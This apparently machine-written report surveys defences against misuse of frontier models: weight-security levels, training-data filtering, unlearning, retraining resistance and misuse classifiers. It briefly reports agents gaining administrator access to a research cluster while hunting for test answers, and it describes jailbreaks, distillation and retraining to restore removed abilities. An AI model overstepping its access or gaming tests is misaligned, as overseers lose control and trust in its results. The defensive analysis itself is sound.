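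In this design, the developer builds a network with no outside connection. Within it, isolated areas called weight enclaves hold the models that need the most protection. Each enclave stays inside one building and runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature. Researchers, or models doing research, can run less thoroughly checked code in confined machines elsewhere on the network. They reach the model through the enclave's boundary, where hardware limits outbound data. The rooms have shielding against radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times.

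A company can't add these protections in the weeks after a worrying test. Builders have to install shielding during construction. Chip makers need to know the security requirements before they finish a design, and new features take years to develop. Vetting enough staff is also slow. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. OpenAI tightened Astra's internal controls within about a day of deciding that it could not rule out critical cyber ability. A developer can change permissions that quickly, but it has to choose its buildings and chips years ahead, based on a forecast of what its models will be able to do.

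The design could also make it impractical to train one model at several sites, because any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the data limit has to be made on encrypted drives. The authors call this an open question and ask for alternatives.

Since the network has no outside connections, it can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that gets value from its models by using them for internal AI research. RAND recommended developing specialized secure hardware for dangerous models that the public also uses. Until that hardware exists, a developer may have to choose between selling access to a model and protecting it from the most capable states.

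Certification is another weakness. Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site manager would decide whether a facility complies, which may not give meaningful assurance. Government involvement could help with certification and vetting, and could give companies access to stronger encryption equipment.

### What developers claim and what outsiders can tell

Anthropic described more than 100 controls under the ASL-3 security standard it applied to Claude Opus 4. They include two-person approval for access to the weights, restrictions on which programs staff computers can run, and early limits on outbound data. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and broad, untargeted attacks by state programmes, but not states that target Anthropic specifically.

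Shortly before applying the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. These are employees who have, or can obtain, lasting access to systems that process the weights, and they are the employees best placed to steal a model. ASL-3 therefore requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's security level numbers and the goals behind them, but not RAND's lists of measures. This is consistent with RAND's advice that the lists should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. It also means that outsiders can't use the lists to confirm a level that Google DeepMind states.

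The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Each developer decides which other attackers to expect based on its models' abilities. The code's measures include encryption, hardened interfaces, staff screening, independent security reviews and a register of every place the weights are stored. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one.

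Outsiders have little evidence about a company's actual security level. In a 2024 report, RAND believed that many organizations already had many of the measures, especially those from the lower levels. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), similarly suggests that most frontier developers might already follow the basic practices. RAND did not test a named company for either report.

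Two incidents provide some indirect evidence about security at Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters during the Hugging Face incident. Neither incident was a theft of weights, so they don't establish either company's security level. But they make it hard to argue that either company could withstand a determined state, since a mistake got past Anthropic's controls and agents looking for test answers got past OpenAI's.

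### Matching security to capability

Frontier safety frameworks differ in how they decide which models need stronger security. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* starts from how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic threat scenario. Google's framework is the most explicit, recommending a security level for each dangerous capability (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company raised the levels for misuse in April 2026.

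| Capability | Recommended level | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that adds severe expected harm | SL2+ | Some of these threats are hard to defend against, but those who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model. |
| Help with cyberattacks that adds severe expected harm | SL2+ | States may want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation reduce the need for costlier security. |
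| Substantial acceleration of AI development | SL3 | A thief could move faster towards more powerful models. |
| Full automation of an AI research team's work | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous systems. |

SL2+, Google's own addition to the scale, is SL2 plus measures such as background checks, teams that look for insider risks, and round-the-clock incident response. These measures are aimed at insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google previously recommended plain SL2 for these capabilities. A member of the research group GovAI welcomes the change in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but objects that the framework still relies on the company's judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

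Google's reasoning about biological weapons has a serious gap, because the person who steals a model doesn't have to be the one who uses it. A skilled group could steal the weights and then sell them, publish them or lose control of them. A novice who could never have stolen the model could then use it. Google itself says a leak could be highly damaging.

The argument about cyberattacks is better, but it depends on timing. If defenders have an equally capable model, they can find and fix the flaws that a thief would exploit, so the stolen copy becomes less useful over the following months. Until then, a state could secretly use the copy against unpatched systems. The argument is therefore strongest when the developer has given defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview, and weakest for an unreleased model, which defenders don't have. Since Google accepts that well-resourced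 states may want such a model, its recommendation means accepting some risk of theft by a state in return for faster development.

One model may have several of these capabilities, so its developer has to protect the weights at the highest level that applies to any of them. For example, a model that writes excellent attack code may also be good at AI research. The lower security level recommended for cyber therefore matters most while a model's research ability is still below Google's thresholds.

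Google also allows itself to use weaker security than it recommends, for example if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Extra security at one company does prevent less harm when a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from a company with weaker protection. But if every company reasons this way, none has an incentive to improve first.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that developers give stronger protection by default to any internal model that poses more risk than their best public one. This rule suits models of uncertain capability because developers can apply it before they finish testing. The comparison can mislead, though, because a public model on the developer's servers has safeguards that a stolen copy lacks. The EU code avoids this problem by comparing a model with those that anyone can download.

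### Copying through answers and leaked methods

Someone can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a person sends a model many requests and trains another model on its answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude this way, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

RAND suggests defences such as limiting the number of requests from each account, looking for suspicious patterns and slightly rewriting the model's answers. The scale of the operation Anthropic described shows why a limit on each account is weak unless the developer also checks who opens accounts. Developers can also hide a model's detailed reasoning, which is more useful for training a copy than the final answer is, but honest customers then lose useful information. RAND's experts were highly uncertain how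 well many AI-specific defences work.

Refusals and misuse classifiers also protect against distillation, because nobody can train on answers the model doesn't give. They help more in biology, where a developer can block the dangerous topics, than in computer security. Mythos Preview's attack skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so someone distilling the model might acquire some of them from its answers to ordinary programming questions.

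A rival that learns how a developer trained its model may be able to build an equivalent one. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They list 44 ways such methods can leak. Limits on outbound data do little to prevent these leaks, because an important idea may fit into a short conversation. The main defence they recommend is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what they need for their part of the work. This disrupts a company's work more than weight security does, because researchers make progress by discussing ideas with colleagues. A developer may therefore reasonably choose a high level of protection for its weights and a lower one for its methods.

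## Reducing dangerous capability in training

No security plan can guarantee that a model's weights won't be stolen, and the harm from a theft depends partly on what the model can do. A thief can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but it still can't help with them if it never learned the dangerous material. Whether a model refuses or lacks the knowledge matters most when the weights may leak or the developer plans to publish them. Customers of a hosted model may hardly notice the difference.

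Anyone with a model's weights, suitable data and enough computing power can teach it an ability it lacks. Inability is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers measure it by how much retraining it takes to restore the missing ability.

### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer uses a program to score each document for dangerous content, removes the documents that score above a chosen cut-off, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous text but also removes more ordinary science. Because filtering comes before training, a developer can use it as a precaution without knowing what the model will be able to do.

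In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering training data still works against someone who has the model's weights. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their filter first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. In one version, a trained classifier then reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

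The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They had trained the unfiltered model until it answered about half the questions correctly. When the questions did not list possible answers, the filtered models scored no better than chance. In the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered scores by less than the best safeguards added after training did. They found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to biology.

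O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand. That is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on. The researchers acknowledge that this resistance is limited, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They suggest that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless WMDP questions and documents alone cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

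Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal signals on a dangerous subject, reduced this ability. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Because a skilled team could supply the documents itself, filtering is probably most useful against novices, who may not know which ones to look for or trust.

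Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared "medium" models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Removing the text lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. This eliminated a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the ordinary tests. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a frontier model with much more dangerous knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the effect would survive retraining, which they left for future work.

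The Anthropic team also tested a classifier based on a larger model, which was the best at sorting artificial examples. But when the team added it as a second check, the trained model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained with no filtering. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer should therefore test a filter by training models on the filtered data, starting with small ones, before relying on it for an expensive training run.

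In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens so that one dangerous passage wouldn't exclude a whole useful document. This requires a classifier that uses the surrounding text, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to software. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering somewhat reduced the model's ability in biology, but caused no loss that they could detect in more distant subjects.

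The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which is encouraging for frontier developers. But larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. Both trends come from models far smaller than those now causing concern, so neither is a safe basis for predicting how well a filtered frontier model would resist retraining.

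Rathi and Radford gave filtered and unfiltered models the same training to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token filtering that hid medical words completely refused about twice as many of these questions as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. This is evidence against the objection that a model may need to understand a dangerous subject in order to recognize and refuse questions about it. However, the model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

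Some developers already filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered an open-weight model's training data, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the training data of most commercial models was filtered, or whether the filtering worked.

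### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering depends on sorting documents correctly. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of hazardous biology documents only at a setting where more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. They studied a method that tolerates more sorting mistakes than filtering does, by steering dangerous knowledge into a part of the network that the developer can later delete.

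The developer reserves a small share of the network for the dangerous subject. When the model trains on a document labelled dangerous, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on a document labelled safe, the developer switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Documents with uncertain labels can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

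Mislabelled documents weaken the removable-part method less than they weaken filtering. Once the removable part has begun to specialize, unlabelled dangerous text still tends to change that part most. Shilov and colleagues tested this with English and Spanish stories by trying to remove Spanish from a small model. Filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories were missed, while the removable-part method declined more slowly.

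*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the basic technique, which Cloud and colleagues used to remove virology from a 700-million-parameter model. After they retrained the model on virology, its prediction error was still 0.182 higher on that subject, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. Shilov and colleagues used their improved version to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of ability in other subjects, the model retained less biology than models trained on filtered data. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

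The method did not make the knowledge harder to restore than strict filtering did. The model regained its biology knowledge after retraining on 92 million tokens, the same as a strictly filtered model, while a more lightly filtered one took 85 million. The method is therefore most useful when a developer can't label its data well. The weights contain the dangerous knowledge until the developer deletes the part reserved for it, so a thief who copies them before then gets all of it. A thief would also get it by copying any complete version the developer keeps for research.

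### Unlearning after training

If a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after training, it may not be able to afford to start again. Unlearning changes the finished model instead. The developer prepares a forget set of examples on the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary ones. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a set of examples. If *F* is the loss on the forget set and *R* the loss on the retain set, the basic method looks for weights *w* that

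minimize λ*R*(*w*) − *F*(*w*).

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the forget set, while the *R* term keeps it low on the retain set. λ sets how much weight the developer puts on preserving ordinary ability. If λ is too small, training can ruin the whole model, because nothing in the formula limits how large *F* can become. Later methods either limit the damage or scramble the model's internal signals on the subject instead. One of these methods, RMU (2024), greatly reduced scores on the WMDP questions while largely preserving general ability.

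Researchers had shown by then that unlearned knowledge often returned. According to O'Brien and colleagues, at most several hundred steps of retraining could consistently undo the techniques they reviewed. Tests in 2025 and 2026 mostly confirmed this. O'Brien's team found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text, so a customer could undo the protection by accident. The same retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

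| Study | Largest model | Subject | Retraining withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Stand-in for biological threats | Document filtering: more than 10 times as much as circuit breaking |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Document filtering: 1.5 times as much as RMU; strictest token filtering: 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Document filtering and removable parts: about 7 times as much as RMU |

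All three studies favour acting during the original training, but the advantage of document filtering ranges from 1.5 times to more than 10 times. The studies differed in subject, model size and measure of recovery, so a developer can't assume any of these multiples holds for its own model without testing it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain mathematically why a model that does badly on a subject may still relearn it quickly. Let *S* be the model's score on the forbidden subject and *g* the gradient of the attacker's training loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights would increase that loss fastest. One small retraining step of size η changes the score by approximately

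Δ*S* ≈ −η(∇*S* · *g*),

where ∇*S* is the direction that raises the score fastest. Unlearning makes *S* small, but nothing in its objective makes this change small. Two models can therefore have the same low score today and gain very different amounts from the same retraining.

The team's experiments fit this explanation. They trained a small model not to reproduce facts about certain authors, then retrained it on other facts about the same people. When they had used the unlearning method RMU, retraining raised a measure of how much the model could reproduce of the suppressed facts from 0.03 to 0.26. As further evidence that suppressed knowledge can remain, Chan and colleagues cite researchers who could still detect hazardous information inside models that appeared, from their answers, to have unlearned it.

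Unlearning can still be useful for a hosted model, whose users can't retrain it freely. It is also quick enough to apply when a late test reveals a problem. But a developer should not reduce the security of its weights just because unlearning has lowered a test score.

### Training that resists later retraining

In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a way to prevent a model from acquiring a forbidden ability after its release. The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and observes which of the network's internal gates become more active. The developer then trains the original model to push the inputs to those gates into a range where the gates barely respond to change, so later retraining sends only a weak signal through them. At the same time, the developer applies ordinary unlearning and trains the model to keep its other abilities.

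The method worked on some small models. In one test, the researchers tried to keep a one-billion-parameter model from learning facts about authors new to it. The highest score the retrained model reached while remaining useful fell from 50.1% to 27.9%, compared with 30.5% for the best older method.

On the study's largest model, which has nine billion parameters, the method worked only when the defender had the attacker's data. When both used the same facts, the protected model scored 45.1% after five rounds of retraining, compared with 90.9% for an unprotected one. When they used different facts about the same authors, the protected model scored 92.9%, so the method gave no protection. This is a serious weakness because a real developer can't know what data an attacker will use.

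Li and colleagues also tested the method on biology and cyber questions, using a model with seven billion parameters. The table shows scores after 125 retraining updates.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| Best older method | 34.8% | 31.1% |
| New method | 34.1% | 30.2% |

The new method beat the best older one by less than one percentage point in each subject. In biology, the closest older method was RMU, which both Shilov's team and Rathi and Radford undid. That suggests this attack was too mild to show which protections would last. It ended after 150 updates, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran up to 10,000 with the same number of examples per update.

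### Genomic models and restrictions on biological data

Some biological models process DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Chan and colleagues explain that these models have no representation of a user's intent and can't refuse a request, so developers rely more on limiting what the models learn and on controls outside them.

Excluding hazardous data from training can give incomplete protection, because others can retrain the model with new data or the model can generalize from the data that remain. Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, had the genomes of viruses known to infect humans excluded from its training data. Other researchers then retrained it with new data, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. ESM3, a protein model, was also trained without sensitive sequences, but testers got it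 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts because it could fill them in from what it had learned about other proteins.

Weight locking is meant to protect open-weight genomic models from retraining. It changes the mathematical structure of the weights so that the model initially behaves as before, but standard retraining is less effective at restoring its virology ability. Chan and colleagues, who helped develop the technique, report that attackers who understood it recovered some of that ability. They recommend it only as an additional safeguard that needs continued testing.

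If retraining a model on the right data restores a missing ability, restricting those data may protect more models than changing any one of them. Chan and colleagues describe a proposal for "Biosecurity Data Levels", under which controls on a biological dataset would become stricter as its potential for misuse by AI increased. These controls would also affect people who build their own models. But researchers use the same data to track outbreaks and develop vaccines, and nobody can take back a dataset that is already public. The proposal is therefore most promising for unpublished experimental results that link changes in a pathogen to dangerous properties.

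### Why cyber skill is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small part of the training data. Knowledge of a particular pathogen, for example, comes from relatively few documents, and a general-purpose assistant can do most of its work without that knowledge. Filtering has been less successful against general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

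Attacking software takes both factual knowledge and general skill. Filtering the training data could remove descriptions of known flaws and published attacks, but it could not easily remove the skills that finding flaws shares with ordinary debugging. Rathi and Radford warn that some text improves an ability without containing any of the knowledge a filter is designed to remove. A debugging guide that never mentions security could improve a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks in this way.

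Removing enough programming material from the training data to prevent dangerous cyber skills would make many commercial models worse at programming, their main use, and would hurt defenders too. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to have its cyber skills, which is a reason to doubt that removing openly offensive material would have prevented them.

The cyber scores that Li and colleagues reported are inconclusive because they come from written questions. A model that can no longer answer them may still be able to attack software if it has the source code and tools. A developer that wanted to reduce cyber skill selectively could focus on the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, which may be partly separable from the ability to find the flaw. Maintainers can often repair a flaw without a working attack. The developer would still have to show that the model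 could not work out how to build the attack from its general programming ability.

### Holding back one skill during reinforcement learning

A developer can also try to limit dangerous skills during reinforcement learning, because it chooses the tasks and the rewards. It could leave out tasks that build a dangerous skill, reward them less, or stop using them once the model's score on a test of that skill reaches a limit. But practice on permitted tasks may improve the dangerous skill anyway.

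According to Help Net Security, Anthropic claims to have limited gains in certain AI research skills in the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, because those skills could speed up AI development. They included designing better language models and optimizing kernels, the programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Anthropic says that the model performs about as well in these areas as the earlier Opus 5.5, and that related abilities such as long programming tasks were unaffected.

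If the claim is correct, a developer can slow progress in one kind of technical work without slowing everything close to it. That would matter for cyber because cyber skill, like kernel optimization, overlaps with ordinary programming. But Anthropic did not hold back cyber skill in the same way. With its safeguards disabled, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published software flaws, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. The claim is also only that gains were limited, so the model still has whatever research skill Opus 5.5 had.

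The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release, but Help Net Security does not mention an outside check of the claim about research skills. A useful check would establish whether the model lacks the extra skill or has learned not to show it. Testers could give the new model and Opus 5.5 the same small amount of practice on kernel optimization. If the new model quickly pulled ahead, that would suggest the restriction is shallow. A generally stronger model might also learn faster, so testers would need to compare the two models' progress on an unrelated skill that Anthropic had not restricted.

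### How to judge a claimed removal

A developer that claims to have removed a dangerous ability should state which ability it means and what it compared the model with. The best comparison is a second model trained the same way but without the removal, as in the studies by O'Brien's and Chen's teams. Few companies would train a frontier model twice, so a developer may have to compare pairs of smaller models and explain why it expects the result to hold at full size.

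The evaluators should then use several tests that differ from each other and from the material the developer used for the removal. O'Brien and colleagues found that some attacks raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions that listed no answers, possibly because the models had become better at guessing. A fuller biology assessment would include written explanations, troubleshooting and tasks with reference documents supplied. For cyber, evaluators should have the model attack recently disclosed flaws in a closed network. They can also look for traces of the knowledge in the model's internal signals. Such traces would be evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed, but their absence would not prove that it is gone.

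An independent team should also retrain the model with its own data and settings. The results on Li's nine-billion-parameter model show why the data must differ from the developer's. The team should retrain the comparison model too, to measure how much extra work the removal causes. It should use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous subject where possible, because a successful test on the real subject creates a dangerous model, which the team has to protect as strictly as the original and delete afterwards.

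Before it starts, the team should agree on an effort budget covering computing power, retraining steps, the amount and cost of data, and staff time and expertise. It should publish this budget with the result, because "resistant to retraining" means little without these figures. For O'Brien's models, the claim would be that they resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens on stand-in questions. A developer that expects a criminal group to steal its weights should set the budget to match the resources such a group could have. The team should also report the score at several points during retraining, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out suggests that a little more effort would succeed.

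Finally, the evaluators should measure what legitimate users have lost, especially in related subjects. They should test general biology, chemistry and medicine after dangerous biological capabilities are removed, and debugging, code review and the repair of known flaws after dangerous cyber capabilities are removed. An average over many subjects can stay the same despite a large loss in one of them.

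If retraining restores the ability within the agreed budget, the developer should protect the weights as if it had never removed the ability. If it doesn't, the developer can count the removal as one reason to expect less harm from a theft, but only for thieves who put no more effort into retraining than the team tested. The developer should repeat the test when better data become available or retraining becomes cheaper.

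## Blocking and detecting misuse of a hosted model

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill from a model can still limit what customers do with it if the model stays on the developer's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI both put several safeguards between a request and its answer, because each one misses things that another may catch. Almost all the published figures on how well these safeguards work come from the two companies.

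### The path of a request

A model's own training may be the first thing to stop a dangerous request, such as a customer asking it to turn a software flaw into a working attack. During fine-tuning, developers reward the model for declining dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones that resemble them. A model that has learned this well can explain the flaw and help repair it without writing the attack, whereas a separate filter can only allow or block an answer. But the dangerous skill is still in the weights, and a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards, may bring it out.

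OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a new jailbreak may succeed more often than the ones OpenAI chose to test. Attackers can also keep trying, so Astra still needs the other safeguards.

A misuse classifier is a separate model trained only to check exchanges for misuse, so a jailbreak that works on the main model may not work on the classifier. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model writes anything. An output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off partway, which catches dangerous answers to questions that looked harmless.

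Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much these checks add to refusal training, using a sample of requests from people whom Anthropic had invited to attack one of its models. A version without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the requests, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure was probably low because the attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

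A probe examines the many thousands of numbers that a model computes internally at each step of writing an answer. It multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a danger score, which may reveal a dangerous subject that the words alone would not. The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the numbers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

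When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it if it is about cyber, and Claude Opus 5 answers it if it is about biology, according to Help Net Security. This fallback reduces the harm from classifier mistakes, because a legitimate user gets a weaker model's answer instead of none, but it doesn't catch any misuse. It is also only as safe as the weaker model. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help with known biological weapons, so Opus 5 needs strong safeguards of its own.

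None of these checks is well suited to catching a dangerous project split across many requests that each look harmless, so Fable 5.2's safeguards also monitor use across requests. For Fable 5, its predecessor from June 2026, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into those to allow, monitor or block (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Monitoring is useful for ambiguous requests because the developer can answer a single question about a network's defences and still notice if the same account asks fifty more.

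Developers can also treat some accounts more strictly than others. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It also gave its monitoring systems more context about those users, to help catch misuse that a single conversation would not reveal. This spares most customers the stricter treatment, but it relies on OpenAI flagging the right people. A security researcher whose normal work resembles an attacker's could be flagged and refused more often, so developers that use this approach should let users contest being flagged.

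Investigators can search stored conversations for misuse, close the accounts involved and look for other accounts belonging to the same group. Searching is often the only way to find people who used a jailbreak before the developer knew about it. The model has already answered them by then, but closing their accounts can interrupt a project that needs many more answers.

Whenever Astra uses tools for a customer, OpenAI also monitors for unauthorized actions by the model itself. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be asked to review the action. If the monitor intervenes in a task run by a customer's own software, the task stops.

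### Building a classifier from written rules

A developer has few real examples of people seeking help with biological weapons, and would not want to collect many. Sharma and colleagues instead generated examples from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing forbidden and permitted content. Their rules for chemical weapons, for instance, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of high-school chemistry.

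A helpful-only model writes requests and answers for each category. Software then produces many variants of each example, including translations, paraphrases and versions that use known jailbreaks, and another model generates new attacks. Anthropic trains a language model to separate the forbidden examples from the permitted ones, adding harmless material to the training set to help it avoid false alarms. The company then chooses a cut-off score for blocking, which involves the same trade-off as filtering training data.

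The rules make the classifier easier to update, because the developer can respond to a new threat by adding a rule, generating new examples and retraining. Other people can also read the rules to see what the classifier is meant to block. But a classifier trained on artificial examples may do worse on real conversations, as one of Anthropic's training-data filters seems to have done on real documents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using training examples that look more like real traffic.

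A probe is harder to train because it has to score an answer before the answer is finished, while the training labels describe the whole exchange. If a harmless opening often comes before dangerous text, ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust the opening. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over the latest 16 tokens, which prevents one odd word from triggering a block. They then give each position *t* in the text a training weight proportional to

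exp(*z*ₜ),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score. Positions that look harmless to the probe get very little weight, so it isn't penalized for giving a harmless opening a low score. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, because in real use it would cut off the rest of the answer.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's researchers published results for three main systems. All the figures are the company's own.

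| | 2025 prototype | Later 2025 version | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | More than 3,000 estimated hours of human attacks | 5,681 automated attacks of kinds left out of training | About 1,736 estimated hours of human attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | More than 95% blocked, against 14% without classifiers | No universal jailbreak; one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
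| Refusals of real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | Higher than the later version | 23.7% on top of running the model | 3.5% of the cost of an earlier classifier system |

A universal jailbreak is a single way of asking that gets past a model's safeguards on most requests in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs correct, detailed answers at many steps. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If a project had ten steps and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because whatever works for one question will probably work for the next.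 The calculation also assumes only one try at each step, so it overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

The two best-known results from 2025, strong protection and few refusals, come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that could not have been sold because it refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The later version was practical, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks. The results show that each goal is achievable, but not that one system had achieved both.

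The 2026 system comes closer to showing this. Attackers had got past the older design with answers that looked harmless when the output classifier read them without the request, so the new classifier reads the two together. The probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. For those exchanges the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

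Most traffic never reaches the classifier that needs more compute, which explains most of the saving. OpenAI has also used a two-stage system. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology. Anthropic's probe instead looks for harmful exchanges from the start.

The evidence that the 2026 system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for the older design. Because the new rate is based on a single success, its 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older rate. Expert attackers outside Anthropic's bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate two-stage version that the programme's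 participants had not fully broken. This took automated tools and substantial effort, both of which a well-funded group could have.

The drop in refusals was also probably smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but an older-style system they measured themselves refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the new system scored requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any.

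A successful jailbreak can make a model less accurate. Two jailbreaks that worked against the older classifiers lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would find such a model much less useful. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

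### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag, on average, 9.5 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones a day.

If π is the share of requests that are dangerous, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged request is dangerous is

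π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*).

In this example the chance is about 0.1%, or one in 1,050. Lowering *f* would change it far more than improving *t* from 95% to 100%, which would have little effect.

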